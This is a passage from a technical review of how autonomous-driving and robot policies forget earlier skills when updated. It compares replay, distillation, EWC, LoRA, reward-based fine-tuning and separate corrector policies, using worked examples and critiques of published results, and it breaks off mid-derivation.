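Replay mixes stored earlier examples into training on new ones, so each step follows g_new + λ g_mem, where g_mem is the gradient on the memory. If the memory represents the old driving perfectly, λ = 1 gives (4, 2) in the two-weight example, which happens to match the projected step. With λ = 0.5, the old loss rises by 0.025 and the new loss falls by 0.225. With λ = 2, the old loss falls by 0.05, but the new loss falls by only 0.15.

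Experiments on physical robot arms show how much forgetting depends on the size of the memory and how often training draws on it. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), Zhu, Hong and colleagues used a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. They taught it five single-arm tasks in sequence, with 500 demonstrations of each, and scored it from 0 to 100. Without replay, scores on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 81.0 points. With replay from a memory of 20% of the demonstrations, they rose by 1.5 points. A memory of 2% still prevented the decline, but with 0.2%, scores fell by 9 points. When only 5% of training batches came from the memory, scores fell by 21.1 points.

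Replay cannot protect a skill that is absent from the memory, because the stored examples contribute no gradient for it. If a rare situation occurs in 50 of about 250,000 examples, and the memory holds 2,000 of those examples drawn at random, there is about a 67% chance that the memory contains no example of the situation. Whether the vehicle still handles the situation after the update then depends on how similar it is to the new corrections and the scenes in memory. Engineers can reserve places in the memory for rare scenes, but only for those they have recognised as worth keeping.

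### Holding old outputs

Distillation trains the updated network to reproduce the outputs of an earlier one, which in a repair would be the deployed checkpoint. The simplest version runs the old network on the new training examples, so it doesn't require storing earlier ones. These inputs are a poor choice for a repair because they hold the policy to its old behaviour around the failure, where that behaviour has to change, and don't directly protect its behaviour elsewhere.

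Dark experience replay, like the stored-responses term in the loss of Gong and colleagues, uses earlier inputs together with the outputs the network gave at the time. These outputs contain more information than a single correct answer. For a planner that scores 4,096 candidate paths, they also record which alternatives scored nearly as well as the best path and which scored poorly. At 4 bytes each, the scores take up about 16 kilobytes per state, usually much less than the camera images.

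Stored outputs include the old policy's errors. If the deployed checkpoint passes cyclists too closely in a stored scene, matching its output trains the updated policy to do the same. Engineers therefore have to remove stored scenes that the old policy handled badly.

Reinforcement learning can use a similar penalty, which grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of its pretrained version. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues used such a penalty. Without it, their policy improved at first and then collapsed, which they attributed to forgetting.

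### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets unimportant weights move freely and pulls important ones back towards their old values. It estimates the importance Fᵢ of each weight as the average squared gradient over old examples. After that, training on the correction needs no old driving data, which helps if the operator has had to delete the recordings. For a network with 7 billion weights, the old weights and importance values take up 56 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number.

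EWC usually keeps only the diagonal of F, so it omits interactions between weights. Suppose an output depends on the sum of two weights, each with an importance of 1. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, but the EWC penalty is 1 (with λ = 1). Raising both by 1 does damage, and the penalty would be 2 with the full matrix, but with only the diagonal it is still 1.

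In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared EWC with replay on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained two large pretrained models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, on ten tasks in sequence. The table shows the average fall in success rate on earlier tasks, in percentage points. A negative number means the success rate rose.

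| Model and task set | No protection | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, LIBERO-Object | 69.6 | 60.8 | −0.7 |
| Pi0, LIBERO-10 | 56.2 | 54.3 | −7.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-Object | 75.2 | 76.6 | 0.4 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-10 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 8.2 |

EWC barely helped. A larger λ would keep the weights closer to their old values, but it would limit how much the policy could learn. Hu and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a robot model by reinforcement learning, a setting in which the model forgot very little anyway. On one LIBERO task set, EWC lowered the final success rate from 81.2% to 66.1%.

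### Projecting away conflicting gradients

Projection methods compute the gradient on old examples at each step and remove the part of the new gradient that conflicts with it, as in the two-weight example. Gradient episodic memory sets one constraint per earlier task. A-GEM, a variant that needs less computation, uses a single constraint on the average over the stored examples.

Because A-GEM checks only the average gradient over the scenarios in memory, it can miss a regression on one of them. Suppose the memory holds two scenarios with gradients (1, −2) and (−1, 3), which average (0, 0.5). The new gradient (3, 4) has a positive dot product with this average, so A-GEM does not change the step. The average old loss falls by 0.02, but the loss on the first scenario rises by 0.05. A separate constraint for every scenario would catch this, but it would require computing many more gradients and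 leave less freedom to learn the correction.

The guarantee also holds only for very small steps. Over thousands of training steps, the curvature described by F can raise the old loss even if every step starts at a right angle to the old gradient. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's movement separately, turn the step away from the projected direction.

### Freezing most of the network

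An adapter is a small trainable module added to a network whose original weights stay frozen. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix:

W = W₀ + BA

Training changes only the matrices A and B and leaves the original weights, W₀, frozen. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, A and B together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Engineers who store A and B separately from W₀ can recover the deployed checkpoint exactly by deleting A and B.

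The policy's behaviour can change even when the original weights are frozen. The layer now maps an input x to W₀x + BAx, so its output changes unless BAx is zero. Later layers keep their weights but receive altered inputs, so their outputs change too. Training only on the failure does nothing to keep BAx small in other scenes.

In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They collected 1,000 images of unusual road scenes and asked each model to describe the objects that mattered. Another language model graded whether the answer identified each annotated object clearly, vaguely or not at all. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5VL scored 36.8 out of 100 before any training on driving. After that training, it scored 23.6 when all its weights were trained and 23.8 with LoRA. LoRA therefore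 prevented almost none of the drop. It also lowered the model's score on traffic questions from 28.7 to 22.3, while training all the weights raised it to 35.4.

Mao and colleagues then kept the original model frozen and added learned prompts, several LoRA modules, and a small network that selects modules to suit the scene. This version scored 29.0 for objects and 41.0 for traffic questions, better than the other two on both, but it still lost about a fifth of the original model's ability to name rare objects.

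Freezing more of the network limits how much it can adapt. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) notes that robot models that keep the vision-language part frozen and train only a light action module cannot fully adapt their internal representations to physical control.

### H2C and the choice of what to replay

*H2C* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of rare examples in a replay memory. The method updates a trajectory predictor, which estimates where another vehicle will be in three seconds, as recordings arrive from one junction or roundabout after another. It needs no signal that the location has changed.

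The memory has two halves. One is a random sample in which every example seen so far is equally likely to be included. The other favours variety. The software compares each new example's gradient with those of some stored examples and tends to discard examples that closely resemble others. Both halves also store the output the predictor gave when it first saw each example. For each half, training adds one loss term for errors against the true path and another for departures from the stored output.

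The researchers tested H2C on four sequences of five to eight locations, with a memory of 2,000 examples, or 0.8% of the data in the longest sequence. They counted a predicted position as a miss if it was more than 1 metre off sideways or more than 1 to 2 metres off lengthways, depending on speed. The miss rate at earlier locations rose by an average of 24.6 percentage points without protection and 1.9 points with H2C.

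The paper reports this as a 22.71% reduction in forgetting, but that figure is the difference in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 92%. The paper also gives 5.26 metres as the average reduction in the growth of position error, but that is the sum over the four sequences, and the average is about 1.3 metres.

H2C has a much smaller lead over other protection methods. With A-GEM, the miss rate rose by 4.0 points, only about 2 more than with H2C, and A-GEM's results often varied by more than that between runs. However, A-GEM had an advantage because it used information about when the location changed.

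Dark experience replay, which selects only at random, did far worse, with a rise of 15.5 points. Lin and colleagues partly blame uneven storage. In one sequence, the miss rate rose by 37.6 points at the first location, compared with 12.8 points at the second, which had twice as many training examples. The model had also gone through one more update since learning the first location than since learning the second, so uneven storage may explain only part of the gap.

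Selecting for variety requires extra gradient computations and may fill the memory with mislabelled examples, since their gradients are unusual too. The experiments also cover only prediction. Lin and colleagues leave testing whether better predictions improve a planner's driving to future work, whereas *ContinualDrive* evaluates updates to planners themselves.

### DeLL and its stored driving patterns

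*Deconfounded Lifelong Learning for Autonomous Driving via Dynamic Knowledge Spaces* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents DeLL, a system that stores summaries instead of recordings, and tests its driving in closed loop. A clustering method groups similar scenes and similar expert trajectories, and opens a new group when the data do not fit the existing ones. DeLL keeps the centre of each group, called an anchor.

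When the vehicle drives, the network compares the current scene with the scene anchors and blends the most relevant ones into its features. It then scores each trajectory anchor and adjusts its shape to fit the scene. New experience can add candidate manoeuvres without replacing old ones. But the weights that score and adjust the anchors still change with every task, so the network can stop choosing a manoeuvre when it is needed, even though the manoeuvre is still in its library.

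Du and colleagues taught DeLL five skills in sequence in the CARLA simulator: emergency braking, obeying traffic signs, merging, overtaking and giving way. After the first skill, they froze the part of the network that processes camera and lidar data. The forgetting ratio in the table is the share of a skill's original success rate that the policy has lost by the end, averaged over the first four skills.

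| Method | Forgetting ratio | Success rate, averaged over the five stages | Reported training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 44.50% | 44.54% | Baseline |
| Replay | 41.52% | 47.57% | 1.35 times the data |
| PackNet | 34.11% | 50.65% | Twice the time |
| DeLL | 33.97% | 50.73% | Same as baseline |

PackNet prunes the network after each task and reserves the remaining weights for that task. It forgot almost exactly as little as DeLL, so DeLL's advantage is mainly efficiency. Even that is uncertain because, according to the paper's conclusion, alternating between clustering and training adds overhead. The experiments also don't isolate the benefit of freezing the sensor-processing part.

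DeLL's success rate in emergency braking fell from 90% after the first stage to 51.67% after the last, a loss that would be unacceptable in a deployed vehicle. Its final overall success rate was 42.73%, compared with 68.63% when it trained on all the data at once. This test is harsher than most repairs because the policy starts with one skill and then learns four large new ones, while a repair adds a small correction to a policy that can already drive. All the results come from the CARLA simulator, and Du and colleagues describe the gap between simulation and real roads as an open problem.

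### Whether large pretrained policies forget less

Several studies suggest that large pretrained models forget less than small ones. When Liu and colleagues replayed 20% of the earlier data, average forgetting was −1.6 points for Pi0 and 2.7 for GR00T N1.5, but 24.5 for a small transformer trained from scratch. When they replayed 2%, the large models lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small ones 40 to 50. With 0.2%, all the models forgot nearly everything.

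After Pi0 had lost a task, retraining with the vision-language part from the later checkpoint restored performance in 6% to 11% of the original number of training steps. The small transformer needed 33% to 187%. An operator could therefore repair some regressions with little retraining if it first detected them through testing.

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated benchmarks such as LIBERO overstate this resistance to forgetting. The tasks resemble each other, and the models' pretraining data may have included them. Researchers also often use data from all the tasks to set the scaling of the robot's actions before training begins, which gives the model information about later tasks. In their experiments on real robot arms, Zhu and colleagues found that a large pretrained model lost most of its earlier skills without replay.

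Replay may also preserve a task only under the conditions stored in its memory. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Pi0 experiment and confirmed that Pi0 forgot almost nothing on the original tasks. It then tested the same tasks with changes such as different lighting, camera positions, object layouts or wording. With these changes, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 40, 48, 42 and 16 points on the four task sets, often to nearly zero after one or two further tasks.

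Some of the information needed for the tasks remained in Pi0's internal features. Ruiz and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict the positions of the gripper and the object from those features. Models trained under the original conditions failed under the changed ones, but models trained under the changed conditions partly recovered the positions. They conclude that the features had shifted out of alignment with the parts of the network that use them. If a driving policy's stored examples are full of dry, daytime junctions, the policy could still lose its skill at the same junctions at night or in rain.

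Published driving models have also lost much of what they knew before driving training. On the rare-object test by Mao and colleagues, nine models retained between 30% and 74% of their original scores. Models trained on several driving datasets generally retained more than those trained on one. The test is based on written descriptions, so it does not show how much worse the models would drive, and a model that had learned to give shorter answers would lose points too. It measures the loss of general knowledge from pretraining, whereas a repair must preserve the skills of a deployed policy.

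How closely the new training data match the model's original data may matter as much as the model's size. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute forgetting in robot models to the mismatch between robot recordings and the text and images used in pretraining. They describe the robot's actions in ordinary language to bring the new data closer to the old, and report that training with LoRA alone then avoids catastrophic forgetting.

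Hu and colleagues reduced the mismatch differently, by letting the model learn from its own actions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model by reinforcement learning with LoRA, one task after another and without replay. On one LIBERO task set, it lost only 0.3 points on earlier tasks. They then changed one ingredient at a time:

| Training | Final success rate | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
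| Large model, reinforcement learning and LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| Supervised training instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| Small model with 12 million weights | 13.1% | 11.4 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 |

The small model's forgetting score looks moderate partly because the model learned so little that it had less to lose. Hu and colleagues use geometry to explain why size helps. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their dot product is near zero. Real gradients are not random, so the researchers also measured how far each new task's gradient pointed towards weights that mattered for pretraining. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

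LoRA's benefit did not depend on a very low rank. At rank 512, forgetting was still only 0.6 points, although LoRA's weight changes were on average about as complex as those from training all the weights. LoRA's changes were about a tenth of the size and more evenly spread across the layers.

Supervised training raises the probability of the target action, however unlikely that action was before. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy has tried, so behaviour tends to move away from the old policy gradually. This can hinder a repair when the policy rarely tries the correct action. If the deployed checkpoint would swerve around a fallen load only once in 10,000 attempts, reinforcement learning will rarely have a successful swerve to reinforce, while supervised training can teach the swerve directly with a single corrective target.

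## Repair by reward and by separate corrective policies

Engineers can repair a policy without specifying the right action. In reward-based fine-tuning, the policy generates several paths for the same scene, a rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Engineers can also leave the deployed policy unchanged and add a second policy that takes over where the first one fails.

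### Scoring the policy's own attempts

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for reward-based fine-tuning. For a scene o, the policy π samples G paths, τ₁ to τ_G, and path i earns a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage measures how far that reward lies above or below the average of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the mean reward of the group, σ is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then minimises:

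Loss = −(1/G) Σ Aᵢ log π(τᵢ | o) + β × drift penalty

This raises the probability of paths with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If four paths score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, the mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the advantages are about 1, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. The drift penalty, weighted by β, keeps the policy close to its starting version, as distillation does.

When a reward sums progress and safety into a single score, a path can score higher even though it is less safe. Suppose progress and safety margin each make up half the score. Path A scores 0.6 for progress and 0.9 for margin, for a total of 0.75. Path B scores 1.0 for progress and 0.6 for margin, for a total of 0.80, so training favours the path with the thinner margin. In a group of only these two paths, their advantages are −1 and +1, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a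 small gap.

When every path in a group fails, training on that group doesn't steer the policy toward a good path. If all the rewards are zero, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the scene. If the rule gives 0.1 to the mildest of four crashes and zero to the rest, that crash gets an advantage of about 1.73, and training makes it more likely. Sampling more paths helps little if good ones are very rare. At the earlier rate of one swerve in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 625 groups of 16 would contain a swerve.

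### How AMPT assigns credit

In *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) address both problems with a method called AMPT. They fine-tuned a planner attached to a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model and tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores one planned path per scene in non-reactive simulation. NAVSIM gives zero to a path that causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, regardless of progress, but progress can still make up for a short time to collision.

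AMPT checks safety before it compares quality. For each scene, the software picks a reference path, the highest-scoring safe path among the human's recorded drive, the starting policy's own plan and a pool of stored candidates. It then adjusts the advantages:

| Sampled path | Advantage used in training |
|---|---|
| Safe, passes the checks against the reference, and no other such sample beats it | max(A, 0) |
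| Safe, but fails one of those conditions | min(A, 0) |
| Unsafe | −λ + min(A, 0) |

One path beats another if it is at least as good on progress, time to collision and comfort, and better on at least one of them. Neither path in the earlier example beats the other, so this comparison alone would not stop training from favouring path B. The reference can stop it. If the reference path has a margin of 0.9, path B's margin is too far below that for training to raise path B's probability. A minimum for progress also stops the policy from improving its margin just by slowing down.

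When every sample fails, reward gives the policy no direction. AMPT then gives no sample a positive advantage and trains the policy weakly towards the safe reference path, which serves as a corrective target. This fallback is unavailable if the pool contains no safe path.

Training with the new credit rule raised the NAVSIM score from 86.5 to 91.0. Ordinary GRPO reached 90.3 from almost the same starting point, so the rule itself added only about 0.7 points.

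The starting policy mattered more. Before the reward stage, Zhang and colleagues trained copies of the policy to imitate extra paths chosen in different ways, then applied the same ordinary GRPO to each copy:

| Paths used for imitation | Score before GRPO | Score after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings only | 86.4 | 90.3 |
| Plus the highest-scoring candidates | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| Plus candidates that no other candidate beats | 87.5 | 86.7 |
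| Plus good candidates close to the policy's own paths | 86.9 | 91.1 |

The two copies that scored best before GRPO scored worst after it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to distant targets, which shift the policy far towards paths that may be safe only if the vehicle follows them exactly. An operator who picks a starting checkpoint by its current score could therefore pick one that responds badly to the repair.

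In its last stage, AMPT looks for paths that beat the current policy's plan and moves the plan part of the way towards them. The blended path can be unsafe even when both original paths are safe. If one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, their average runs into it. So the software scores every blended path again, and in one round it rejected 10,351 of 39,261. Three rounds of this stage raised the score from 91.10 to 91.45.

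### What 93 repairs and 20 regressions refer to

Zhang and colleagues also compared results on each of 658 scenes where the original imitation policy had failed all five attempts. A scene counts as passed if the planned path scores above zero.

| | AMPT passes | AMPT fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO passes | 347 | 20 | 367 |
| Ordinary GRPO fails | 93 | 198 | 291 |
| Total | 440 | 218 | 658 |

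The 93 repairs and 20 regressions are relative to the ordinary GRPO policy, so they are the changes an operator would see in these scenes after replacing that policy with AMPT. Relative to the imitation policy, the same table shows 440 repairs and no regressions, but regressions were impossible because the imitation policy failed every scene in the set.

Some of the 440 repairs may be luck. A policy with a 20% chance of passing a scene has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so the old policy would probably have passed a few of these scenes on another attempt. Luck affects both updated policies, so it is unlikely to explain the gap of 73 scenes between them. The pass mark is also lenient. One "repaired" scene scored 0.583 even though its time to collision was still unacceptable.

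The full test set has 12,138 scenes, and Zhang and colleagues give no such count for the 11,480 outside the selected set. If AMPT broke just 1% of those, that would be about 115 regressions, more than the net gain of 73 in the selected set. The final policy left the drivable area in 2.01% of all scenes, or about 244, but only 218 of the selected scenes still fail, so at least 26 failures are outside the selected set. If the selection was complete, the imitation policy passed each of those scenes at least once in five attempts, but the averages for the full test set don't show how many of the failures are regressions.

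### MindDrive's decline with further training

The policy in *AMPT* plans once per scene, whereas the policy in *MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drives whole routes in the CARLA simulator and learns from the outcome. One part of the model chooses a manoeuvre, such as slowing down or changing lane, and another turns it into a path. Reinforcement learning changes only the first part. The reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision, running a red light, ignoring a stop sign or straying from the route, any of which ends the run. Training again includes a drift penalty.

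The policy practised on 44 routes. In each round it drove them five times, and training then updated the weights. Fu and colleagues tested it on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive:

| Rounds | Success rate (%) | Merging | Overtaking | Emergency braking | Giving way | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.30 | 30.26 | 66.67 | 60.00 | 33.33 | 56.91 |
| 1 | 48.61 | 28.95 | 64.44 | 60.00 | 50.00 | 54.26 |
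| 2 | 55.09 | 32.89 | 75.56 | 68.33 | 50.00 | 57.89 |
| 3 | 53.24 | 34.21 | 64.44 | 66.67 | 50.00 | 61.05 |
| 4 | 46.30 | 27.63 | 53.33 | 61.67 | 50.00 | 54.21 |
| 5 | 45.12 | 28.37 | 48.89 | 61.07 | 40.00 | 55.38 |

The success rate fell from 55.09% after two rounds to 45.12% after five, below where it started. Fu and colleagues attribute the fall to catastrophic forgetting. They think training fitted the policy to recent drives, and the policy lost what it had learned from imitation.

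There is some evidence that the policy lost earlier skills. Overtaking ended almost 18 points below its starting level. In a separate two-round experiment without the drift penalty, the success rate was only 46.73%, which suggests that moving too far from the starting policy is harmful. But the penalty also makes training steadier in general, so forgetting may not explain the low success rate. Emergency braking and giving way ended slightly above their starting levels, so not every skill declined.

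Errors in the training signal could cause a similar decline. The algorithm relies on a second network that estimates how well a drive will end, and Fu and colleagues attribute the dip after one round to that network's poor early estimates. They do not show that its later estimates were accurate.

The reward may also have encouraged the policy to stand still. If a policy completes a route in 30% of attempts and incurs a penalty in the rest, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, ignoring the discount on later rewards, which is worse than the zero it would earn by not moving. Before reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded on about 30% of the practice routes, and a growing tendency to stand still would fit the steep loss in overtaking. A breakdown of the later failures into collisions and stalled drives would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't include one.

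Part of the drop is probably due to chance. The ten-percentage-point difference is about 22 of the 220 routes, or roughly two standard errors if the two results are independent. Fu and colleagues also used the same benchmark results to choose two rounds as the best setting, which tends to exaggerate the peak.

Comparing performance on the practice routes and the other routes after five rounds would help separate these explanations. A policy that had overfitted to its practice routes should still do well on them and worse elsewhere, whereas faulty estimates would probably lower performance on both. Fu and colleagues made this comparison only for their chosen version. Its success rate rose from 29.55% to 38.64% on the practice routes and from 54.71% to 59.41% on the others. Performance still fell on some practice routes, which a lack of practice cannot explain.

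### Testing and retraining in a loop

MindDrive's decline is a reason to test after every round rather than train for a fixed time. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues at Graz University of Technology built a loop of training and testing in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (2024), using the game Super Mario Bros. and small grid mazes.

The testing software first searches for any sequence of actions that completes a level. Whenever the search hits a fatal state, it backs up to an earlier point and tries different actions. These earlier points make good tests because both death and survival are possible from there. The software then places the policy at each point and records whether it survives the next few steps.

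To repair the failures, the software randomly varies the successful sequence and keeps the variants that also complete the level. It takes the parts of these sequences near the failed tests and mixes them with the policy's own recent play. The share of corrective examples rises gradually from zero to half, so the training data do not change abruptly. The software then tests the policy again and adds any new failures to the old ones for the next round.

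In level 4, the first repair fixed most of the failed tests but caused failures elsewhere, making the policy less safe overall. The second repair fixed most of these new failures, although one test still failed in three of five repeated experiments. Continuing ordinary training for 15,000 episodes also reduced safety.

On Level 3, the policy passed nearly all the tests after the first repair but still played badly, because it kept dying at a point that no test covered. Tappler and colleagues had to find that point from the length of the games and add examples for it by hand.

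The paper reports that failed tests in one maze fell from 16% to 0.62%, but the accompanying chart's scale ends at 3%, so the first figure may be 1.6%. The loop also requires restarting the game from any chosen point, which is possible for a car only in simulation.

### Adding a corrector beside the old policy

A separate corrector leaves the old policy's weights alone. A switch c looks at the current state x and decides which policy drives:

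π′(x) = π₀(x) if c(x) = 0, and π_fix(x) if c(x) = 1

If the switch never fires during a drive, the vehicle behaves exactly as before, so a regression can occur only in drives where the switch fires at least once. But a switch that fires wrongly in only 0.1% of decisions, independently each time, will do so at least once in 18% of drives with 200 decisions.

In *DeFIX*, Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues (2022) built a library of policies to correct the original policy's failures. The original, trained by imitation in CARLA, could brake but not overtake, so it got stuck behind stopped vehicles. They rebuilt one such failure as a short scenario and trained a second policy on it by reinforcement learning. A classifier used the camera image and other sensor data to choose between the two policies at every step.

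| Policy | Route completed, short routes (%) | Route completed, long routes (%) | Driving score, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 90.10 | 75.40 | 33.17 |
| Corrector alone | 30.14 | 5.17 | 4.15 |
| Both, with the classifier | 96.34 | 89.61 | 39.42 |

The combined system got past all six stopped vehicles. The corrector could barely drive on its own, so the result depended heavily on the classifier switching to it at the right moments. Handing control back to the original policy halfway through overtaking would also be dangerous, because that policy follows the planned route and would steer back towards the stopped vehicle.

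The classifier may also learn to switch too late because of how its training data is labeled. The software labels a state for the corrector only when the reward has dropped to zero or below, which Dagdanov and colleagues take as a sign that an infraction is occurring. A late switch may do little harm behind a stopped vehicle, but it could be fatal if a pedestrian steps into the road.

The researchers trained and tested only one corrector, in a single simulated town. They must retrain the classifier from scratch for each new corrector, and the retrained classifier may get some of the old choices wrong.

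### Switching only when confident

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) use a stricter switch in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*. Their learned policy takes over from a rule-based one only when the rule-based policy seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to a policy that keeps learning as it drives in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*. They report that it matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage, in simulation and on an experimental vehicle. They also demonstrated the vehicle at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics.

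Such a switch can protect performance during learning. Suppose the old action has an expected score of 70 and the new one an estimated score of 80, give or take 15. The new action could score as low as 65, so the old policy keeps control. If more data narrow the range to 80 plus or minus 5, the worst case rises to 75 and the new policy takes over. More training can then extend the use of the new policy without exposing the vehicle to the new policy's early mistakes.

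This protection depends on accurate ranges. If the switch requires 95% confidence and the new action is no better than the old one in 1,000 situations, the switch may still choose the new action in as many as 50 of them. The error rate can be much higher if the new situations differ from the training data. Individual runs can also get worse even when the average improves.

### ADReFT and the cost of false alarms

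Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ADReFT*, trained a corrector that adjusts only the throttle and brake. The network's monitor estimates how dangerous the current state is, given the driving system's chosen action. Another part of the network proposes a new throttle or brake setting. A switch applies the proposal only if the monitor's estimate exceeds a threshold and the proposal is more cautious than the original action.

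To train the monitor, the researchers labelled a state as dangerous if it came within 3 seconds of a collision or if another object was less than 1 metre away. The corrector first learned to brake as hard as possible in every dangerous state, then used reinforcement learning to find gentler responses that still avoided the crash.

Cheng and colleagues tested it in CARLA on two driving systems, Roach and Pylot. Each system faced 200 scenarios that it had failed and 200 that it had passed. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper:

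| Corrector | Roach: repairs | Roach: regressions | Pylot: repairs | Pylot: regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time-to-collision rule | 116 | 6 | 84 | 3 |
| Detector of unusual states, with hard braking | 113 | 15 | 69 | 9 |
| ADReFT before reinforcement learning | 175 | 24 | 144 | 0 |
| Full ADReFT | 181 | 11 | 157 | 5 |

Half of the test scenarios were failures, a far higher share than a deployed policy should have. In the earlier example of a checkpoint that fails 50 of 1,000 scenarios, Roach's rates would give about 45 repairs and 52 regressions, so the corrector would cause more failures than it fixed. Pylot's rates would give about 39 repairs and 24 regressions. For Roach, repairs and regressions are equal when the original system fails about 5.7% of scenarios. These figures may be too pessimistic, because the passing scenarios also came from software built to find failures,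 and ordinary traffic may trigger fewer false alarms.

The monitor often raised false alarms, even in the tests. Only 55% of the states it flagged for Roach, and 52% for Pylot, had a danger label. It also missed about 20% of the states labelled dangerous for each system. The labels are rough, so some of these apparent errors may be reasonable. Most false alarms did not cause a collision, probably because the corrector can only make the action more cautious.

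Missed states matter most when they delay the response. A monitor that misses a fifth of dangerous states might miss only the first fifth of each 3-second warning period, which still leaves the vehicle 2.4 seconds to brake. With the same miss rate, it might instead miss the whole period in a fifth of cases, and those vehicles would get no warning. A lower threshold would catch more dangers earlier but also produce more false alarms.

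In the tests, the corrector had perfect information about nearby objects, which a real vehicle would not have. The corrector also cannot steer, so it cannot fix a failure that needs a swerve. Cheng and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

A separate corrector can reduce the number of simulations engineers need to check for regressions. They can run the switch that activates the corrector on stored simulator runs of the deployed checkpoint, without letting the corrector take control. If the simulator is deterministic and the switch never fires in a run, the repaired system would drive that run identically, so engineers need to simulate only the runs in which it fires. If it fires in 300 of 10,000 stored runs, they can skip the other 9,700. They couldn't skip those runs after updating the policy's own weights, because the update could change any of them.

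## Measuring what an update fixed and what it broke

After retraining a policy, engineers have to decide whether it drives better than the deployed one. The answer can depend on the test they use, the earlier version they compare it with, and how they average the results. Li and colleagues built ContinualDrive to measure how much these choices matter. They updated two planners in several ways, saved every intermediate version, and scored the same versions under each choice. In the 24 main runs, no final version drove measurably better than the deployed one.

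### How ContinualDrive works

The benchmark simulates updating a planner with new recordings after its release. The training data are 413,939 samples of human driving from nuPlan, which the researchers sorted into seven groups by scenario type. The planner trains on one group at a time, making 20 passes through each. This produces seven new checkpoints, each of which could in principle be deployed.

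The deployed PlanTF passes 32 of the 56 main test scenarios, and the deployed Diffusion Planner passes 48. PlanTF is a transformer that imitates human drivers, and Li and colleagues trained its deployed checkpoint themselves on 300,000 samples from three scenario types. Diffusion Planner produces a path by gradually removing noise from a random one, and its deployed version uses the weights its developers published.

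Each planner went through four kinds of update:

- Full fine-tuning changes all the weights.
- Adapters alone train modules with 1.62% as many weights as PlanTF and 0.61% as many as Diffusion Planner.
- Adapters with replay also train on 512 stored samples from each group the planner has finished.
- Adapters with projection remove the parts of each gradient that would most affect the response to earlier groups.

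The memory and the projection hold nothing from before deployment, so they can only protect what the planner learns from the first update onwards.

Every combination of planner and update ran three times, for a total of 24 core runs with 32,420 weight updates each. Two of the three runs used the same order of groups but different random seeds, which control details such as data shuffling. The third run reversed the order.

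For open-loop tests, the researchers used 5,120 samples from recordings that no update trained on. For closed-loop tests, they drew 64 scenarios of 20 seconds each from the same pool, with eight from each of the seven trained groups and eight from high-speed driving, a group no update trained on. The driving score runs from 0 to 1. After seeing the first results, they built a larger panel of 720 scenarios, including 630 from the seven trained groups, and used it to compare the deployed checkpoints with the final versions from eight of the runs.

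The group names often don't match what the planner is trained on. In five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples show the situation in the name. The group for following a lead vehicle consists mostly of scenes without one. The training samples in the pick-up and drop-off group show only car parks, although nearly all its test samples show pick-up and drop-off areas. A low score on a group therefore doesn't show that the planner has lost the skill the group is named after.

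### Why backward transfer misses early damage

Write Q(i, j) for the score of checkpoint i on the group that the planner learns at stage j, with higher scores being better. Checkpoint 0 is the deployed one and checkpoint 7 is the last. The change from the deployed checkpoint is:

Δ_final = (1/7) Σ [Q(7, j) − Q(0, j)], summed over all seven groups

Research on continual learning more often reports backward transfer, which compares the final score on each group with the score just after the planner learned it:

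BWT = (1/6) Σ [Q(7, j) − Q(j, j)], summed over the first six groups

The sum leaves out the seventh group because the final checkpoint is also the one just after that group's training. To see how the measures are related, split the change on one group into two parts:

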